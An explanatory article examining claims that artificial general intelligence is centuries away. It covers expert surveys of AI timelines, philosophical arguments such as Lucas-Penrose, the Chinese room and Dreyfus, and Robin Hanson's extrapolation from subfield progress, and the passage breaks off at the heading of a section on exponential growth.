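# Arguments that artificial general intelligence is centuries away, and how progress in statistics and decision theory bears on them

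## What the claim says and who has made it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as a competent human. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold, and their forecasts of when a machine will reach it range from "already" to "never". A few researchers and writers have put the date centuries away. Their reasons include the complexity of the mind, the field's slow progress in past decades and the number of ideas they think are still missing.

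Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, gave one of the best-known versions in 2008, which the online forum LessWrong reproduces on a page about AGI skepticism. He said "I doubt it will happen in the next couple of centuries" because he thought life and intelligence were far more complex than enthusiasts believed. He has since changed his mind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), recalled answering 2200 when the writer Martin Ford surveyed AI researchers for a book in 2018. He wished he had said 2300, the year he had been using in recent talks. The economist Robin Hanson estimated in the 2010s that AGI was two to four centuries away, by extrapolating from how far subfields of AI had come in the previous couple of decades.

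These three forecasts make different claims. Hofstadter's "it" referred to the scenario of the "singularitarians", who expect machine intelligence to rise rapidly to far above the human level, which is more than AGI requires. Brooks named a single year. Hanson's figure holds only if the past pace of progress continues, so anyone who expects the pace to change can accept his arithmetic but reject the date.

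### Never, centuries and decades

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives. It gives the chance of arrival by 2030, by 2050 and so on, and may leave some probability for never. People usually summarise a timeline by its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median leaves out most of the distribution, which can mislead readers badly when timelines are long.

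A forecaster might think there is a 20% chance that present methods are enough, in which case AGI arrives within 30 years. Otherwise, she thinks, it needs ideas that nobody has had yet, and has no chance of arriving in the first 30 years and a 0.25% chance in each year after that. Her probability that AGI has arrived is then 20% by year 30, about 33% by year 100, and 50% only by year 218. She can truthfully say that her median date for AGI is more than two centuries away, and also that AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving within 30 years.

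The example depends on her yearly odds falling once the early chance has passed. If she had given every year the same probability, a 20% chance over 30 years would have put her median only about 93 years away. So anyone who grants a real chance of early arrival but still puts the median centuries away needs to explain why success becomes less likely per year if it does not come soon. They could argue that AGI needs ideas we don't have, but slow and steady progress would not explain the decline.

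People who say AGI timelines are long may be making any of four claims. The first is that AGI is impossible, and someone more than 50% confident of this has no median date. The second is that the median date is centuries away, which concedes that AGI will probably arrive and leaves a fair chance that it arrives soon. The third is weaker: there is a sizeable chance, say 20% or 30%, that AGI will take centuries. A person can believe this and still have a median of 2050. The fourth is that AGI is decades away, which once sounded bold and now often sounds cautious. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, described this change in a TED talk quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He said that people in the field had expected AI in decades or centuries, and that it might now be only a few years away.

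People often use arguments for one of these claims to support another. If a critic shows that current systems lack some ability that every competent adult has, it follows that AGI is not here yet, but that is as compatible with its arrival in 2035 as in 2335. A proof that no machine can do some task necessary for AGI would support "never" and give no reason to expect AGI in 2300. The LessWrong page defines AGI skepticism to include objections to AGI in the near future, and it lists Hofstadter as a skeptic alongside the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computing pioneers Gordon Bell and Gordon Moore. A person can fit that definition by doubting that AGI will come soon, without believing that it is centuries away.

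### Statistics and decision theory

The systems that changed people's minds are products of statistical learning, which means fitting a model to data so that it predicts well on cases it has not seen. To build a spam filter, for example, an engineer collects thousands of messages, each labeled as spam or not, and a program adjusts its numerical settings until its predictions match the labels. The filter is then judged by how often it classifies new messages correctly. A large language model starts from the same principle on a much larger scale, predicting the next word of a text instead of a spam label. Theorists study what such fitting can guarantee, for instance how many examples a learner needs before its predictions are reliable.

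Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Its standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a walker rates a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a soaking at 0, and any walk with an umbrella at 8. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is less than 8, so she should take it. If the chance is 10%, the expected utility of leaving it is 9, so she should leave it. She can use statistics to estimate the chance of rain from past weather, and decision theory to choose what to do given that estimate. A general intelligence would plausibly have to do both well, which is why people cite progress in these two fields, or the lack of it, as evidence about how far away general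 intelligence is.

Forecasters also use statistics to estimate when AGI will arrive. Hanson extrapolated a rate, and others count how often past inventions succeeded or fit curves to survey answers. This use is separate from statistics as a research field, whose results are part of what the dispute is about. Finding a way to learn from far fewer examples would bear directly on how far off AGI is, while a better way to average survey responses may make the forecasts more trustworthy but would not bring AGI any nearer.

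### How common the view is

Of the people Ford interviewed for his survey, 18 gave a year by which they thought there would be at least an even chance of AGI. The mean was about 2099. Brooks, who said 2200, described himself as an outlier, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil stuck with 2029. With so few answers, one person can noticeably move the mean. Without Brooks it would have been about 2093, and with his later choice of 2300 it would have been about 2105. All three means put AGI about eighty years away, and only Brooks expected it to take two or three centuries.

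Older polls are harder to interpret, and people on both sides of the debate have cited them. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports on one sent to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society. None of those who replied chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". But Oren Etzioni, who ran the poll, had asked about superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds, which is harder to achieve than AGI. The most popular answer also covers both 2045 and 2500, so the poll doesn't show how many Fellows expected it to take centuries.

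Müller and Bostrom (2025) reported much earlier dates in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a paper on a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. The typical respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. That leaves at most 10% for all later dates, including those centuries away, and for never. But their sample leaned towards believers in AGI. Of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended a conference devoted to AGI, and only 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* makes this criticism of the survey, and a recent review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), raises a similar concern about expert surveys generally.

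The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, all surveying researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. HLMI is a stricter standard than AGI because machines must beat human workers on both quality and price at every task. A forecaster's date for HLMI should therefore be no earlier than their date for AGI.

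In the 2023 round Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gathered answers from 2,778 researchers. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116. The difference of about seventy years is peculiar, because occupations consist largely of tasks, and a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues admitted that they did not know the cause. They suggested several candidates:

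- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Respondents to the automation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and this may have made the difficulties more vivid.
- Some may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" and not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction.

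The gap appeared in the first round, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that round's forecasts as 45 years until HLMI and 122 years until full automation. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the gap also appears in the newest round. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

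| Survey taken in | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of full automation by | Wait for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 122 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 93 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 74 years |

Only the automation question ever produced a median more than a century away, and by 2023 its median was 2116, slightly less than a century away. None of the combined medians reached two centuries. The 2023 survey also gave a median of 2047, so people could cite either date as the experts' forecast for human-level AI.

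Portfolio reports that the 2024 round drew 1,580 usable responses from nearly 20,000 invitations. It adds that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. When the results appeared, the answers were more than 18 months old and predated every system released in 2025 or 2026.

Opinion also did not move steadily towards earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019, whose respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can. A small group of them had also answered the 2016 survey, and their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that the change could easily be due to chance. The large shift towards earlier dates came between 2022 and 2023, after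 the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The form of the survey's questions affects the results almost as much as the choice of respondents. AI Impacts gave half its respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. In 2023 the first group put HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The results also depend on how the analysts combined the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. That judgement strongly affects dates as remote as 2116, because respondents in the fixed-year group usually gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. If a person's 50% point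 lay beyond the last of those years, its date came from extending the fitted curve.

The definition of AGI alone can shift a forecast by decades. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to automate given shares of the tasks that humans do for pay. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. A forecaster who requires AGI to automate every task may choose a much later date.

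A small online poll by the news site Cybernews gives a rough idea of how many researchers now think AGI will never arrive. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that among 103 researchers asked in October 2026, 3.9% (four people) thought AGI unachievable and 22.3% thought it already existed. Including that 22.3%, 66% thought AGI was already here or would arrive within five years. Yet 52.4% of the sample said that AGI needed a fundamental discovery, so at least 18% must have held both views. The poll is too small to carry much weight, but it shows that some researchers think AGI needs a fundamental discovery without thinking it is centuries away.

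The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs its own panel. *Introducing LEAP* describes this three-year survey of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. The experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast it would progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out an error in its framing of a question that required forecasting other people's judgements.

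The wording of a question can also rule out "centuries" as an answer. For example, a pollster might ask experts to assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and name the year, then ask how likely it is to arrive by then. The experts might give a median year of 2050 and a median probability of 80%.

If a question supposes that AGI arrives before 2100, nobody can answer "centuries", and even Brooks, with his 2300, would have to name a year in this century. We can recover an ordinary timeline by treating the imaginary panel's two medians as one person's opinion, though this is a simplification because they summarise different answers from many people. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then half of 80%, or 40%. The unconditional median falls where the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, which is some way after 2050 and still before 2100. The remaining 20% covers arrival in 2110, arrival in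 2400 and no arrival at all, and the two medians don't determine how it is divided among them.

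## Arguments that the mind is too complex for machines

Others besides Hofstadter have drawn conclusions about AI from the nature of the mind. They have argued that machines will never match it, or won't for a very long time. Most of these arguments give no idea of how much work remains or how fast people are doing it, and we would need some idea of both to get a date.

### Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher John Lucas (1961) tried to prove that no machine could be a complete model of a mind. He relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. For any consistent system strong enough to do basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in this system". If the system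 could prove the sentence, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove it, so the sentence is true.

Lucas's argument has four steps:

1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so it corresponds to a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the machine cannot produce as a truth.
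3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. A device that kept adding such sentences forever would not help either, because some finite rule would have to govern it, and the enlarged system would still have a Gödel sentence.

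The usual reply is that step 3 assumes too much. Gödel's theorem shows that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, so a person must know that the system is consistent to assert the sentence. Suppose that the person is herself a machine and that the system describes her own reasoning. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Both she and the system can prove that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, but neither can prove that the system is consistent.

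Lucas anticipated this and answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, and that we have to assume we are consistent to think at all. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that we might have to assume this and still be wrong. It also describes the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's objection that, if the mind does correspond to a formal system, the system may be so complicated that nobody could ever write down its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it was true.

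The physicist Roger Penrose defended a revised version in 1994. He supposes that some formal system captures all his reasoning. He claims to know that his reasoning is sound, meaning it never leads him to a falsehood. The system must then be sound too, and must stay sound if we add the assumption that he is that system. He can therefore see that the enlarged system's Gödel sentence is true. But the enlarged system cannot prove that sentence, even though it is supposed to capture his reasoning. He concludes that no formal system captures it.

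The philosopher David Chalmers thought the argument's weakest point was Penrose's claim to know that he is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed to the history of the four-colour theorem, which concerns how many colours a map needs. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that nobody refuted until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors and that only their "unassailable" beliefs need to be sound, but McDermott found this too vague. The Wikipedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument* reports a consensus among experts that the argument fails, but not about where.

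Even if Lucas's argument worked, it would not rule out AGI. He accepted that a machine might outdo human minds in nearly all respects, and he called the question it could not answer "niggling". AGI only has to match competent humans, most of whom have never worked out a Gödel sentence. Lucas also allowed that engineers might one day build a system so complex that it answered Gödel's question correctly. He wrote that they would then have created a mind and not a machine, but most people would call such a system AGI.

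The argument also relies on a hidden assumption, identified by Armstrong and Sotala (2012) in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, that a real program on a real machine behaves more like a logically perfect reasoner than like a person. Real programs run out of time and make errors, as people do.

Penrose thinks that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, and that scientists will not understand it without a much deeper grasp of physics. If AGI needed that understanding, it would have to wait for the new physics, but we can't tell from the Gödel argument whether that would take twenty years or five hundred.

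### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published his best-known thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the book prescribes, and passes back answers that a native speaker might have written, but he doesn't understand a word of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to their shapes, as the man does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

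Many critics reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes may understand Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. The critics can insist that there would then be two sets of abilities in one head, and neither side has convinced the other.

Hofstadter gave a different account of meaning in a 2023 podcast interview, Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*. In the 1960s he had written a program that produced grammatical sentences from randomly chosen words. He thought its words meant nothing because they did not track anything in the world. He held that symbols gain meaning when they correspond to real things systematically and consistently over a long time, and that the words of recent chatbots increasingly did so. He rejected the view that these systems only manipulate symbols.

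A forecaster doesn't need to settle this dispute. Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so he cannot use the thought experiment to show that a machine would perform worse. Armstrong and Sotala note that some versions of the argument would stand even if an AI behaved exactly like a human. They still draw a weak prediction from it: someone who believes Searle should think that modifying human brains is more likely to produce something that seems conscious than writing algorithms is. That prediction is about which project would succeed and includes no date.

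Searle's conclusion matters for AGI only if we define AGI as requiring real understanding. It would then support the claim that a system can never achieve AGI purely by running a program. It does not rule out other kinds of artificial system, because Searle regarded the brain as a kind of machine and allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers could think.

### Skill and rules

Another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, attacked the symbolic AI research of his time in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In symbolic AI, researchers write down facts and rules in a formal language, and a program derives conclusions from them. Dreyfus thought skilled people mostly don't work this way. An experienced driver, for example, sees without consulting a rule that the car ahead is about to pull out.

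Dreyfus argued that everyday skill rests on a sense of what is relevant, which people acquire through their bodies, their needs and long practice. He did not think this sense could be turned into explicit rules. A rule such as "slow down near schools" has exceptions, and the driver needs judgement to recognise them. If the judgement comes from a further rule, that rule will have exceptions too. Since a symbolic program has only explicit facts and rules, he concluded that it could not have everyday skill.

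He was largely right about symbolic AI. In the 1980s, programs with hundreds of hand-written rules could give useful advice in one medical or engineering specialty but failed outside it. In 1984 the researcher Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. His team entered millions of facts and rules over several decades without getting close to general intelligence.

Dreyfus was less successful when he used how people do a task to infer what a machine would need for it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had nothing like a grandmaster's sense of which moves deserve attention, but it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second.

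Dreyfus's main argument was against explicit rules about driving, chess or conversation. It does not apply to systems that learn from data, because nobody writes such rules for them. A defender might object that the computer running a neural network still follows rules, but these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers.

Dreyfus thought neural networks were more promising than symbolic AI. But in a 1988 article, he and his brother Stuart argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a human-like body. Language models count against this, because they have no bodies and learn mostly from text, yet usually pick out what is relevant in an ordinary question. He may still be right about physical skills, but a machine could do nearly all cognitive tasks without them.

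Dreyfus showed, at most, that researchers would not reach AGI by writing down rules. How long that would delay them depended on whether they had another method, and Frank Rosenblatt had built an early neural network in the 1950s, well before Dreyfus's book came out.

### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote an article for *MIT Technology Review* disputing Kurzweil's forecast that AI far beyond the human level would bring about a "singularity" by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their reasoning as a series of premises. AGI needs software as well as hardware, and researchers could get the software in three ways: by understanding the brain scientifically, by duplicating a brain without fully understanding it, or by creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was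 likely to succeed by 2045.

They based much of this on what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They argued that each discovery reveals more detail to explain, so progress slows where Kurzweil expected it to accelerate. They also thought that a brain scan would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with a bird, in which a complete diagram of its anatomy would not let anyone simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together.

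*Existential risk from AI* quotes Allen and Greaves as supposing that the singularity "might one day occur" but would be "a very long time coming". To turn this into a date, we would need to know how many layers of complexity there are and how sharply the brake slows progress. Suppose that the first layer takes 20 years to understand and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before. Three layers would take about 73 years, five would take about 149, and ten would take about 519. The total ranges from decades to centuries even though the brake is equally strong in all three cases. AI Impacts similarly objects that slow progress and a long way to go do not show that researchers will miss a particular deadline.

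Kurzweil replied that Allen and Greaves had greatly overestimated how much there is to understand. The design of the brain is in the genome, which is fairly small. Its three billion letters would take up about 750 million bytes, and Kurzweil's *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* puts this at only 30 to 100 million bytes after compression, because so much of the genome repeats itself. He thinks the brain looks far more complex than its design because growth applies the same instructions repeatedly, with random variation. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, which disputes his view, quotes him as calling this "a level of complexity we can handle".

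This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that engineers would have to specify every connection in the brain separately, but it is a poor guide to how long the work will take. Cells carry out the genome's instructions, and the result depends on the chemistry of those cells and on years of experience after birth. A short set of instructions can also be very hard to interpret. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) reports that Kurzweil himself agrees with one of his critics, the biologist PZ Myers, that nobody could work out how the brain functions by examining the genome. The post predicts that people will eventually build an artificial brain but declines to guess when, which seems reasonable given only an estimate of complexity.

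Another reply is that builders don't need to understand what they build. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves would say that the bird comparison already answers this, and nobody has yet simulated a working human brain from a scan. But the objection has proved strong against their third premise, about creating intelligence from scratch. Engineers who train a language model choose its architecture, data and training method, and the training process sets billions of numbers that no one can fully interpret. AI has advanced in this way while neuroscientists remain far from a full account of the brain. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it has held back AI research far less.

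### Complex systems and mathematics

The entrepreneur and scientist Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI will never be built. A computer can only run mathematical models, they say, so building AGI requires a mathematical model of the abilities that make up human intelligence. Those abilities belong to a complex system, the brain and body, whose parts keep changing how they interact. The system constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and its behaviour depends on context and on its own history. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematics cannot adequately model systems like this.

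They don't think machine learning avoids the problem. A learner needs past examples that are representative of future ones, and they argue that no collection of past conversations can meet this requirement, because complex systems keep producing new kinds of behaviour. Their argument rests on the nature of complex systems, unlike the formal proofs of intractability that some computer scientists have offered.

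One reply to these arguments is that an AGI would not need a model that predicts exactly what will happen. Meteorologists cannot say what the weather will be on a given day next year, but they can simulate a year of realistic weather. Similarly, no one can predict exactly what a friend will say over dinner, but an AGI would only have to say something sensible in return. Armstrong and Sotala make a comparable point about a theorem that no algorithm can do better than average in every possible circumstance. The theorem allows an algorithm to beat every human in every situation that a human will ever meet, even though it seems to exclude general intelligence.

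Critics of arguments like this one also question whether AGI has to model the brain, since aeroplanes fly without modelling birds. A child learns to converse from a limited sample of past conversations, so changing conditions don't make this impossible for every learner. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that children do not learn by fitting mathematical models, but then they need to show that no computer can do what children do instead, and the unpredictability of complex systems doesn't show that.

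Landgrebe and Smith argued in a 2019 paper, *There Is No Artificial General Intelligence*, that no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality, and that machine learning could not be extended to cope with it. Chatbots have since become able to hold long, coherent conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith can say that this still falls short of full generality, and chatbots do make strange mistakes. But their argument gave no reason to expect this much progress.

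The argument could support "centuries" only in a weaker form, in which the problem is that today's mathematics is inadequate. AGI would then have to wait for better mathematics, and we would need a separate reason to think that would take hundreds of years.

### What the brain proves

People often respond to all these arguments by pointing out that general intelligence already exists. Brains consist of ordinary matter, and evolution produced them without any plan. The laws of physics therefore allow at least one arrangement of matter that yields general intelligence.

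The existence of brains shows that general intelligence is physically possible. It doesn't quite show that a computer could have it, because Penrose can reply that brains use physics that no computer can reproduce. That conclusion also requires the premise that a computer can carry out whatever the brain does that matters for intelligence. Most AI researchers accept this premise, and nobody has found a process in the brain that clearly violates it.

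We also can't infer from the brain how hard AGI is to build. Evolution took more than half a billion years to get from the first nervous systems to humans. Optimists note that engineers have goals and can work much faster than evolution, as they did with flight. Pessimists note that evolution involved trial and error across an enormous number of organisms. Some forecasters have tried to estimate how much computation it would take to repeat that process.

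There is also a selection effect, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Even if intelligence had evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone asking how it arose would live on a planet where it had. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Someone who fully accepts the argument from the brain could still expect AGI in 2030 or in 2500.

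### Why Hofstadter changed his mind

Hofstadter told Kim that he had long accepted that machines could in principle rival human intelligence, but had thought it would be "hundreds of years" before anything came remotely close to a human mind. He had formed his idea of computers around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. He saw AI as the attempt to make these rigid systems behave as if they were fluid, and that goal seemed almost infinitely far away. He described no calculation behind the figure, which came from the distance he perceived between a rigid machine and a mind he thought immensely complex.

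By 2023 he no longer trusted that judgement. He said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines might soon be far more intelligent than people. When people asked him what he meant by "soon", part of him said five years, part of him said twenty, and part of him had no idea.

Hofstadter mentioned that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, that later programs had beaten some of the best Go players, and that translation programs had kept improving. He also mentioned the systems that followed, which could answer difficult questions intelligibly and even write poetry. A skeptic could have dismissed the chess or Go result on its own, because both games are narrow tasks. Hofstadter was more impressed that programs had reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another, at an accelerating pace.

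The design of language models surprised him as well. Signals in these networks pass only from input to output, and he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of such a system. He had made loops and self-reference central to his theory of the mind. The success of networks without loops made him suspect that the mind was less "impenetrably complex" than he had imagined when writing his books. That supposed complexity had been his reason for expecting a long wait.

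The evidence on this point is weaker than Hofstadter suggested. Commenters on *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post with excerpts from the interview, pointed out that a language model has a kind of loop, because it adds each word it produces to its input and then runs again. Its computation can therefore continue for as long as it keeps writing. A theory that thought needs loops could survive the success of these models, though Hofstadter would still have been wrong about how elaborate the loops must be.

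He did not think the systems of 2023 had caught up with people. ChatGPT had recently offered him a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false for *n* = 1. But he noticed that such nonsense was becoming rarer. His change of mind was not a sudden reaction to ChatGPT. According to the forum post, he had expressed similar worries in private since at least 2014, though he later criticised the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public.

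## Extrapolating from slow progress in AI subfields

Hanson's forecast of two to four centuries came from a calculation, which makes it easier to examine than Hofstadter's. He was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he went back to a conference on probability-based AI, the area he had known best. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that this area had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked experts he met at talks and workshops to make the same estimate for their own subfields, and got answers from about 15.

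### Hanson's calculation

Hanson was asking about fractional progress, the share of the distance to human-level ability that a field covers in a given time. His method has four steps:

1. Ask someone with about twenty years in a subfield what share of the distance it has covered since then.
2. Assume that the subfield will keep moving at the same average speed.
3. Divide 20 years by the share to get the length of the whole journey. An answer of 5% gives 400 years, and 10% gives 200.
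4. Subtract the 20 years that have already passed, which leaves 380 or 180.

He wanted people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because otherwise they could define the field in hindsight by whatever had gone well.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers. Some of them appear below, with the years left at the stated speed.

| Expert | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Years left |
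|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 |
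| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |

Because the method divides by a small number, it magnifies small disagreements. For progress on language, the difference between Cardie's estimate of 20% and Kautz's of 10% adds a century to the forecast. Probably no one can tell 5% of the way to human-level analogy from 10%, but the choice between them moves the date by 200 years.

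Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable. Faltings thought that programs had passed human level at this twenty years before, and Kautz agreed. But Rossi thought that constraint reasoning had come 10% of the way to human level and was slowing down. Perhaps she had a broader skill in mind, such as working out what the conditions are. If so, experts in neighbouring fields were estimating progress toward different goals.

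The sample was also haphazard. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed the early surveys, noted that the respondents were the people Hanson happened to ask.

In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that half the subfields would reach human level in two to four centuries, and argued that AGI would take even longer because it probably needs most of them. This argument also assumes that the subfields advance separately. That assumption is wrong if one method advances many of them together, as language models have done for translation, summarising and answering questions.

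Hanson also used steady progress to argue that AGI is unlikely to arrive surprisingly early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that an average wait of two centuries would mean a 1-in-200 chance each year only if AGI came in a single unpredictable leap. He thinks innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, with a few larger ones, and gave the speed of the best locomotives since about 1800 as an example. If AI progresses this way and is clearly not close to AGI, the chance of AGI in the next five years is much lower than 5 in 200. His view therefore implies a fairly narrow distribution of arrival dates, centred far in the future.

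### Why experienced researchers gave longer estimates

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in its 2016 survey. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same calculation to both sets of answers, counting from 2020 and assuming human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 |
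|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Mitchell's answer alone implies 372 more years from 2020, which is 400 years minus the 20 she was looking back on and the 8 between 2012 and 2020. The survey's estimate of 36 years is about a tenth of that, and it matches the median the same researchers gave when AI Impacts asked them directly for a date.

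Much of the difference comes from experience, possibly because progress has sped up and people who arrived recently have seen only the fast part. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance to human level in one decade and 15% in the next. A veteran of both decades has seen 20% covered in 20 years and expects to wait another 80 years. Someone who joined halfway has seen the field cover, in 10 years, about 16% of the distance that remained when they joined, and expects to wait another 53 years. Both describe the past correctly, but if the pace keeps tripling every decade, both are far too pessimistic, because the field will reach human level in about 13 years.

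Hanson's explanation is that veterans know more. He told AI Impacts that they can look at a success like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and list the assumptions that made the problem easier. Newcomers are more tempted to think that a machine that can do this can do anything.

The respondents' own reports support the first explanation, though Hanson may be right about how people react to demonstrations. In the 2016 survey, 67% said that progress in their subfield was accelerating, as did four of the nine people whose views on this Hanson recorded. AI Impacts notes that if the acceleration is temporary, the veterans' longer estimates may be the better guide.

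Experience doesn't explain the whole gap between 142 and 372, and the 142 comes from only eight people. Hanson's respondents also worked on subjects such as analogy and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named as a subfield. Grace (2015) suggested in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that Hanson's small sample might have happened to include slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

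### The objection from exponential growth

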